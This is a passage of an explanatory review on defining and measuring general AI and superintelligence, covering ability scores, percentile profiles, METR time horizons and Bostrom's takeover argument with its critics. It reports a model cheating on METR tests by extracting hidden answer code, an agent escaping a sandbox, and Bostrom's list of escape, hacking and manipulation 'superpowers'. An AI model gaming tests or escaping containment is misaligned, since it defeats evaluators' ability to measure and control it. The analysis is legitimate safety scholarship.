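These scores are now out of date, but researchers still rely on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026), for example, takes its frontier model's scores from this table.

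The total depends heavily on how the list divides up abilities. Three of the ten concern memory, so memory makes up 30% of the total. If we merge those three into one ability, average GPT-5's scores within it and weight the resulting eight abilities equally, its total rises from 57% to 65%. The weights inside each ability matter too. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, and so is planning. Changing the averaging rule has an even larger effect, as Fourati found. (He worked from a total of 58%, while the paper now gives 57%.)

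Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% for speed and zero for storing memories would earn nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say that a system with a total of 90% and no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

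The choice of abilities matters at least as much as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the theory's physical and sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, because they wanted to measure only mental ability. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of the total score for generality. A program with perfect reasoning and no body could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme but at most 50% under the other.

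The 100-point scale also can't measure superintelligence. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis can't score higher on that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and provide no test for it.

### A profile with no total

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind went further in 2026 by dropping the total score. They divide thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

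To test a system, researchers first give it many tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty. The tasks should be secret, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check them. Next, a large and representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States) does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of these people the system beats in each of the ten faculties, with a margin of uncertainty for each percentile.

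This baseline is easier to beat than the one in Levels of AGI, at least on specialised knowledge. In most countries fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a system could reach the 99th percentile of the general sample on medical questions and still know less than most doctors. To reach the 99th percentile in Levels of AGI, it would have to beat 99 doctors in a hundred.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as one that can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty taken separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be one in eleven. In that case, a machine that passed would be more consistently good than the other ten people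 in eleven, who would each be below the median in at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues treat such a result in a machine as a sign of "significant cognitive weaknesses".

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what counts as part of the system. When a model keeps a whole project in its context window (the text it can take in at once) because it can't store memories, Hendrycks and colleagues see a workaround that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools. They admit this is awkward, since looking up historical dates online doesn't show that a system remembers them.

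Burnell and colleagues have so far only proposed a plan for testing, and the profiles they draw are of hypothetical systems. They say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

A percentile shows what share of people a system beats, but not whether it can do a particular job. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict this by rating tasks and systems on the same 18 scales. Some scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. Two more cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

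For each scale, written guidelines explain how demanding a task is, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A language model, GPT-4o, used the guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with those of a panel of five people. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's results on each scale. A standard curve of this type is

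P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where d is the demand of the question, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. When the demand equals the ability, the chance of success is one half, and this is how Zhou and colleagues define ability. To separate the scales, they fit each curve only to questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other.

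Meta's Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions many times in the test would push that percentage below 40%, while the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also wouldn't change if better models came out, since it doesn't depend on how other systems or people perform.

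The scales are most useful for predicting failure. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the task demands 4. A prediction method based on these ratings worked better on unfamiliar kinds of task than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried. However, their questions were all text, and few tested social or spatial reasoning.

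Percentiles and ability scales do not show what a system will choose to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the ability scales to measure propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. Burnell and colleagues also want separate tests for propensities.

### Classifying an invented system

Suppose a hypothetical system called Heron is tested on 100 cognitive tasks. It beats every person at 20 of them, including mathematics and programming. It scores between the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults on 45 more, and between the 50th and 90th on another 20. It scores below the median on the last 15, including reading cluttered pictures and remembering last week's work, though it still does better than an unskilled person on ten of these.

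On the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues use, Heron gets 10 each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; 9 for reasoning; 8 each for working memory and hearing; 7 each for retrieving memories and speed; 6 for vision; and 0 for storing new memories. Compared with Burnell and colleagues' sample, it is at the 99th percentile in reasoning, the 98th in problem solving, the 90th in generation, the 75th in social cognition, the 70th in attention and the 60th in executive functions, but only the 40th in memory, the 35th in metacognition, the 30th in perception and the 5th in learning. On Zhou and colleagues' scales, its ability is 5 in logic, 4.8 in verbal comprehension and 2.5 in spatial reasoning.

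| Scheme | Verdict on Heron |
|---|---|
| The three tiers | general AI, for want of anything better |
| Morris and colleagues | Expert AGI if "most" means over 50% of tasks, Competent AGI if it means 80%, Emerging AGI if it means 90% |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | G.4, majority of domains |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 75%, so not yet AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | below the human median in four faculties out of ten |
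| Zhou and colleagues | no category, but a prediction for each task |

The last two rows are the most useful to someone deciding which jobs to give Heron, because the label "Competent AGI" doesn't distinguish between jobs. With k set to 2, Heron has about a 5% chance of success at a job that demands 4 in spatial reasoning and less in everything else, such as rearranging a warehouse from a written description. Its chance is about 83% for a contract that demands 4 in comprehension and less in everything else.

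Suppose Heron's developers make it perfect at storing new memories. Its total on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale rises to 85%, and its percentiles for memory and learning should rise too. If they instead make it a hundred times better at mathematics, its total stays at 75%, it stays in the same cell of the DeepMind grid, and its reasoning percentile can rise only from 99 to 100. These schemes therefore track progress towards human level well but hardly register progress beyond it.

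### Above the best person

A percentile ranks an AI system by the share of people it outperforms, so it can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. Suppose the best human translator makes five mistakes per hundred pages, one machine makes four, and another makes one per ten thousand pages. Both machines get the same percentile, though only the second has a large lead over the best human.

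Comparison with a real sample of people reaches its limit even sooner. If a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of the population would beat it. In a country with 50 million such adults, up to about 150,000 people could still be better. The sample also has only about a 1% chance of including anyone from the best hundred-thousandth of the population. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

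Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit in principle, so later researchers could add tasks at level 7 or 8. But somebody has to write those tasks and check the answers. Checking is possible in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof that no person could have found. It is much harder for a business strategy, since it may take years to find out whether the strategy was good, and even then luck may explain the result.

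Tests drawn from human psychology also miss some abilities. Psychologists found the abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory by studying how people's scores differ, so an ability that everyone has to the same degree, or that nobody has, wouldn't show up in their data. Burnell and colleagues mention that some AI systems can sense distances with lasers (lidar) or take in text without seeing or hearing it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

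Human abilities can also be a poor guide to what limits a machine. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems" and leave them off their scales. Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities a fifth of the total score.

This objection matters more for superintelligence than for general AI. A list of human abilities is the right place to start when judging whether a machine can do what people can do, and the machine doesn't need abilities outside the list to meet that standard. But the list may leave out a machine's most important advantages, which matter when judging how far it has gone beyond people.

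### A profile or a word?

Ability profiles are harder to use than a single word. A newspaper can't fit 18 numbers in a headline, and a minister who asks whether a system is dangerous won't want ten percentiles with error bars. But "AGI" is ambiguous. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a survey that asked AI researchers about two related milestones. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A headline could call either one AGI, and readers who assumed the wrong milestone would misdate the forecast by 69 years. Sarma and colleagues add that experts still disagree considerably when they use the same definition, so clearer terms would remove only part of the dispute.

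*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) combines an ability profile with graded levels. A system gets a separate score for each family of abilities, based on the set of tests in that family where it does worst, and reaches a level only if every score passes the threshold for that level. This provides both a single label and detailed scores. But one weak ability can keep the whole system at a low level, as Heron's memory would, however good Heron became at everything else. The labels can also mislead, since the paper calls its fourth level "AGI" but describes it as the behavioural counterpart of "superintelligent" performance.

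In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks if independent judges could use these definitions to settle whether AGI has arrived. The review rates each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria.

| Criterion | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges can turn it into a test | partial | high |
| It requires breadth | high | high |
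| It is explicit about autonomy | high | partial |
| It specifies the standard of comparison | partial | high |
| Its results stay comparable over time | partial | partial |

Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, loses marks because it describes what a good benchmark would need without supplying one, and because its percentiles need further specification. It gains marks for its separate scale for autonomy. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition gains marks for using established human tests and naming the well-educated adult as the standard, but it leaves unclear whether a system that only responds to prompts can qualify. Neither definition is better on every criterion, but both do at least as well on each as OpenAI's charter, which gets "partial" on all five.

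The "high" rating for testability is generous to Hendrycks and colleagues. The criterion requires a test whose outcome competent judges would agree on, but they say that their tests vary in precision and that different people could reach different totals. Aguilera Briones also warns that a test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine. One person assigned the ratings and says that independent raters still need to check them.

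The review also records who controls each definition but doesn't score this. DeepMind wrote Levels of AGI, remains closely involved in revising it and choosing its benchmarks, and builds systems that the levels would rate. Aguilera Briones treats this as an interest to disclose, not as evidence of bias. The review doesn't rate the framework by Burnell and colleagues, who want an independent third party to audit their tasks and the results. An audit would address part of the concern, but the auditors would first need the secret tests that DeepMind and outside academics were still building when the framework came out.

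## Would it be better to name specific abilities and effects?

An employer deciding what work to give an AI system would find it more useful to know how long a job the system can finish, or how quickly it would learn a new one, than to have a grade for its overall intelligence. A finance minister may care more about what AI will do to wages and growth. Several proposals therefore name one ability or effect that matters directly, instead of grading overall intelligence.

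### How quickly a system learns

Goldfeder and colleagues think "general" is the wrong word for both people and machines. They want the field to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They call testing skills one at a time a "Sisyphean endeavor" because there is no end of skills to test.

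The three tiers don't capture Chollet's distinction between skill and speed of learning. Suppose one system knows tax law but needs months of retraining whenever the law changes, and another knows no tax law but could learn it in an afternoon. Both might count as general AI, but a company expecting a tax reform would want the second.

To measure how fast a system learns, we have to choose the accuracy at which it counts as having learned. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy in two hours but never gets past 90%, while another takes five hours to reach 80% and nine to reach 95%. The first is faster if the threshold is 80%, but only the second ever reaches a threshold of 95%.

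Somebody also has to decide which tasks are important. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and societal agreement as possible standards, but leave the choice to others because they think it hardly affects their argument. They are right about the argument for adaptability, but the choice does affect the measurements. Judged by economic value, learning to design a cure for baldness might count for more than learning to design a drug for a disease that mostly affects poor people, while a public vote would probably reverse the order.

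The word "superhuman" brings back the problem of the human baseline. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, yet their definition requires an SAI to exceed humans, without specifying which ones. According to their abstract, an SAI must exceed humans only at "anything important that we can do", but the formal definition covers any task humans can do. No system could meet the formal definition, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. The proposal works better without the word "superhuman", because researchers could then rank systems by how fast they learn an agreed set of tasks and would not have to decide when one had become an SAI.

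### How long a task it can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, expresses ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The system is usually several times faster than the person.

They began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the length of each task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI system then tries each task about eight times,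 and the researchers fit a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system has an 80% chance at a half-hour task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real systems' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

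A 50% success rate can include some tasks that a model always completes and others that it always fails, and an employer would want to know which kind a job is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time at a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

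The horizon separates systems that the three tiers put in the same category. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Both were broad systems with many weaknesses, but only o3 could finish a small piece of professional work. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months, and that it would pass a working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued.

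Progress has since been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in a little over seven months. Forecasters who follow the measure closely have also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

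### What the horizon leaves uncertain

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one system's horizon. Kwa and colleagues ignored failed human attempts when they timed the tasks, although 272 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks failed. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The choice of people to time matters even more. On some of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a "five-hour task" may be an hour's work for someone who knows the project.

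METR is also running out of long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set took people 16 hours or more, which is why the November update added longer ones. With so few long tasks, cheating can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

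When AI ability is measured by how long tasks take people, equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks taking thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has this fault. No AI test has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale.

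The largest dispute is over how well the horizon predicts real work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, and a computer can check whether the AI succeeded. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes for Google.

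A gap that wide is hard to explain away, but some of it may come from how the comparison was made. METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours. Naam derived it from Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Critics have also told him that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would shorten the companies' horizons even if the AI weren't at fault. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index.

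The measure is also limited as a test of superintelligence. It defines a task's length as the time a person needs to finish it, so a task that no person has ever finished has no measured length. METR can estimate the length of a hard programming task, but any figure for settling the Riemann hypothesis would be made up.

### Automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). The group mainly wants to predict when AI will take over the work of improving AI, and it defines a series of milestones in the forecasting model it released in December 2025.

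| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | replace all the company's researchers too |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | beat the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person beats the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | match the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
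| Superintelligence | beat the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they beat the median professional |

The first two milestones are much clearer than "general AI", because a company can see whether it still needs its programmers. They also apply to a system that is poor at everything else. The third again requires a unit. Suppose the median researcher makes one useful discovery a year and the best makes four. By subtraction, the best is three ahead of the median, so a superintelligent researcher has to be six ahead of the best, at ten a year. By ratio, the best is four times as good as the median. Doubling that lead means multiplying by four twice, so a superintelligent researcher has to make 16 times as many discoveries as the best, or 64 a year.

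Companies also set milestones. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But its definition of the intern doesn't include a success rate. Udinmwen reported two months after the announcement that OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The announcement and this report can both be true if the intern sometimes finishes a long task and often fails at a short one.

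A test of a single research skill could be more exact. Suppose a model and several human experts each design experiments and draw conclusions from them, and the same coding agent runs all the experiments so that programming skill can't affect the comparison. If the model achieves the same results with 100 hours of computing as the best expert does with 200, it is twice as efficient as that expert at choosing experiments.

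Such a test would leave out other kinds of research judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing the next experiment towards a given goal may be a different skill from deciding which goal is worth pursuing, in which case "research judgement", like "intelligence", is too broad a name.

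Another approach is to measure people and AI together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. It also covered only one task, and even an accurate figure for one task wouldn't give the speed of research as a whole. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to rise more slowly than the amount of code and number of experiments it produces, because research has many bottlenecks.

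### Judging AI by what it changes

The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effect. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters sometimes express this as a rate of economic growth, such as 30% a year. At that rate the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at the current rate of about 3%.

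The definition does not specify how the AI works or how broad its abilities are. A collection of narrow systems that ran farms, factories and laboratories could be transformative, but a superintelligence would not be if its developers kept it switched off. The three tiers do not capture this difference because they classify systems by what they can do, regardless of use. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment by organisations and the resulting change in society as three separate stages for the same reason.

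The weakness is that nobody can confirm the third stage until it has happened. Before then, "this AI is transformative" is a forecast about customers, regulators, power stations and rival inventions as well as about the AI. Even a sudden jump in growth would not confirm it immediately. World output grew by about 6% in 2021, roughly twice the usual rate, because economies were recovering from the pandemic. Economists would need several years of figures to rule out a rebound, and then have to estimate how much growth there would have been without AI. Historians still disagree about growth during the Industrial Revolution, the original comparison, and in the 1980s they sharply reduced their estimates of how fast Britain's economy grew in that period.

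One could define transformative AI as AI that *could* transform society if people used it widely. People could then apply the term earlier, but they would again need a list of abilities and a theory of which ones would be enough. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for signs that come before the transformation, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. These signs are again time horizons and research milestones. Such abilities matter because of their possible effect on society, and people can measure them while there is still time to prepare.

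### Superhuman services without a superhuman mind

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions the assumption that superhuman performance has to belong to one system. Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and then stop. One service develops new services, so the collection can build a specialist for an unfamiliar task. AI could also speed up its own development this way without any single system needing to rewrite itself, because AI research consists of many tasks that separate systems can automate.

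In the three-tier scheme, every member of this collection would be narrow AI, but together they might outperform people at virtually everything. Whether the collection would be a superintelligence depends first on whether it counts as one intellect. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence allows a group of smaller minds, and in his subtitle, Drexler calls comprehensive services a form of general intelligence. People would still choose the collection's goals, but that doesn't disqualify it, just as waiting for a prompt doesn't disqualify a chatbot.

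A collection of services can do worse than human experts on a whole project, though, even if each service makes fewer mistakes than they do on its own step. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a different service does each one correctly 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the project, it succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power 20). Human experts get each step right only 97% of the time, but they talk to one another and catch four mistakes in five. That reduces their error rate to 0.6% per step, so they succeed about 89% of the time. To find out whether the collection was superintelligent, somebody would have to test it on whole projects, including ones for which no service existed at the start.

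Drexler's main prediction has so far been only partly right. Companies do connect AI models to tools and run many agents at once, but the agents often all use the same general-purpose model. GPT-6 Astra books tennis courts and proves theorems without a separate system for each.

### What a list of abilities misses

A list of specific abilities includes only those that someone thought to list. METR set out to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could finish, and discovered that the model was also good at finding flaws in the test. Nobody had listed that ability, and it may matter more than the difference between an 11-hour and a 20-hour time horizon.

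Abilities can also be harmless or unremarkable until a system combines them. Writing a convincing email, finding a weakness in a company's software and remembering a plan for three months are separate skills. A system with all three could run a long fraud that a system with any two could not. Zhou and colleagues' scales cover 18 abilities, which form 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, and no laboratory tests them all.

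"Superintelligence" can cover AI abilities that a list of specific ones leaves out. Similarly, many hospitals tell nurses to call the emergency team when a patient's pulse or blood pressure passes a set limit, and also when a nurse is simply worried about the patient. Worry is a vague criterion, but it covers conditions that the measurements miss. The general factor in test scores gives some support for using a broad term in AI, since a model that improves on many tests has probably improved at things nobody tested. The AI Futures Project names research abilities separately in its milestones and still uses "superintelligence" in the last row.

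A general claim is also easier to refute. If somebody says that a system is far better than people at virtually everything, any failure in an important field counts against the claim, including failures at tasks nobody had thought to test when they made it. A failure at diplomacy would not count against the narrower claim that the system has a time horizon of 200 hours on software tasks.

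## Do risk arguments and rules for AI need the category of superintelligence?

The best-known argument that AI could end in disaster comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, which has the category as its title. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, complains that the book never sets out its argument explicitly, and reconstructs it. The part about danger has four premises:

1. People will probably build a superintelligence within decades or centuries.
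2. Some superintelligent agent will then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
3. It will probably use this advantage to take most of the resources it can reach, including those beyond Earth.
4. It will probably use them in ways that conflict with human values.

The premise about strategic advantage relies on superiority in nearly everything. A system that outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task must also outperform them at whichever tasks decide a struggle for power, so nobody has to work out which tasks those are. The premises about resources and values concern the system's goals. Bostrom supports them by arguing that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He calls the second claim the orthogonality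 thesis, and his standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

### Six abilities that might be enough

Bostrom also lists six abilities that would matter most in a struggle for power, and he calls each one a superpower when a system has it to an extreme degree.

| Ability | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | make itself or its successors more capable |
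| Strategy | reach distant goals against intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | recruit supporters and talk its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | escape, steal money and computing power, take over infrastructure |
| Technology research | invent weapons or means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | earn money to buy influence and equipment |

A superintelligence would have all six, but the argument may not depend on all of them. A system that earned or stole enough money could pay people to do what it did badly. Bostrom considers an engineering AI that is superb at designing molecular machines but has no other skills. He thinks it could conceivably produce an overwhelmingly powerful technology, though somebody else might have to decide how to use that technology.

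Some loss of control has already happened without superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. Escaping from a sandbox is far less serious than overpowering every government, but it shows that a system can get past a safeguard without being better than people at nearly everything.

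A narrower advantage might be enough for an AI to take over, but superiority in everything comes much closer to guaranteeing a takeover. People who want to stop a system will look for whatever it does worst, just as people did to beat the Go program KataGo with an amateur trick. A system that is brilliant at hacking but has no grasp of strategy might give itself away early.

Extending a risk argument to systems short of superintelligence also can't lower the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century, and that half of these cases end in a takeover. That gives a 10% risk. If there is a further 30% chance that the most capable system has only a narrower advantage, and one in ten of these cases ends in a takeover, the total rises to 13%. Considering only superintelligence leaves out the extra 3%, which even someone who doubts that superintelligence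 is possible has to take into account.

### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will surpass us and escape our control requires general intelligence, the kind people have, which lets them think about which goals are worth having as well as how to achieve them. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has been given. A machine with general intelligence could question a goal such as making paperclips, which a machine with only instrumental intelligence could pursue forever.

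Müller and Cannon say that if both claims use "intelligence" in the same sense, at least one of them is false. General intelligence would not be compatible with just any goal, and instrumental intelligence would not be enough for AI to surpass us in the way the argument requires.

The best reply is to use the instrumental sense of intelligence throughout. Hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons research are ways of achieving goals, and a system could be far better than people at all of them without questioning its own goals. It might even be good at moral philosophy and still keep its goals, because it could understand an argument for giving up a goal without wanting to give it up. One reader replied to Fodor that some of the world's most famous intellectuals made dangerous moral errors despite their ability to reflect.

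This reply preserves the argument about risk but gives up part of the category. In 1998 Bostrom counted general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence would be much better than we are. If wisdom includes choosing good goals, a superintelligence in that sense would be less likely to want a universe of paperclips, and the machine to fear would be one that was superhuman at nearly everything except wisdom. Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would be a danger from superintelligence, so the remaining disagreement is partly about the name and partly about how much a machine could do with instrumental skill alone.

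Fodor made a similar criticism in 2018, but he distinguishes three senses of intelligence and argues that none of them makes every step of the argument likely. Intelligence may mean having a high value on a single scale, being able to do most human cognitive tasks, or being good at prediction and planning. He thinks that rapid self-improvement is likely only if intelligence is a single quantity, that a machine would gain all six superpowers only if it had the full range of human abilities, and that it would keep absurd goals only if its intelligence were limited to prediction and planning.

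Fodor's point about self-improvement goes too far, because several abilities can drive one another's growth without adding up to a single quantity. Suppose an AI's skill at programming is 1 and its skill at choosing experiments is 2, each on its own scale. Every year, each rises by half the other's current level. After three years the levels are 5 and about 5.1, and from then on both grow by about 50% a year. Other abilities might not grow at all, so the result could be a savant system, which is dangerous for the reasons in Bostrom's table but isn't a superintelligence by his definition.

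### Power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) would drop the concept. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that "intelligence" and "superintelligence" are too vague to support clear thinking about advanced AI, and that the concern should be power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Human brains have hardly changed in tens of thousands of years, yet tools, knowledge and institutions have made people far more powerful, and they see AI as another such tool. They also doubt that machines will greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance and people's resistance to persuasion limit what anyone can achieve.

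On this view, the useful question is how much power people give an AI system and how they keep control of it. Engineers can already restrict what a program has access to, monitor and audit it, and build in a cutoff that stops it when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

A system's power does not always match its intelligence. In August 2012 a faulty trading program lost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Nobody would call the program intelligent, but it had permission to trade. A far more capable system that could only answer questions on a computer without an internet connection could not have made those trades.

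But how well people can control a system depends partly on its abilities. A limit on access works only if the system can't find a flaw in it, and an audit catches only the tricks that the auditors can recognise. People will also want to give more power to more capable systems. A company that trusts its software with small purchases and gets good results will soon try larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a risk assessment should consider what a system can affect, but it also has to consider how good the system is at hacking and deception to judge whether the safeguards will hold. These are specific abilities, and a system can have them without being superior in nearly everything.

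### Who gains from the word?

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to the term on political grounds. He calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power" that turns immediate questions about surveillance, jobs and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles. He points out that the people who warn most loudly about these systems run the companies that build them. They make themselves indispensable, he argues, by presenting themselves as reluctant guardians against a catastrophe, and warehouse workers whose movements algorithms track get less attention.

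The companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't prove them false. Many people who warn about superintelligence also have no AI company to promote. Signatories of an October 2025 public call to prohibit it included Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. O'Sullivan's main American example is mixed evidence that the subject takes governments' time away from more immediate harms. He says President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered civil rights and labour but placed its most forceful obligations on developers of the largest models. The order identified those models by how much computing went into training them, so even these obligations did not need a definition of superintelligence.

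### What the definitions would mean to an official

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

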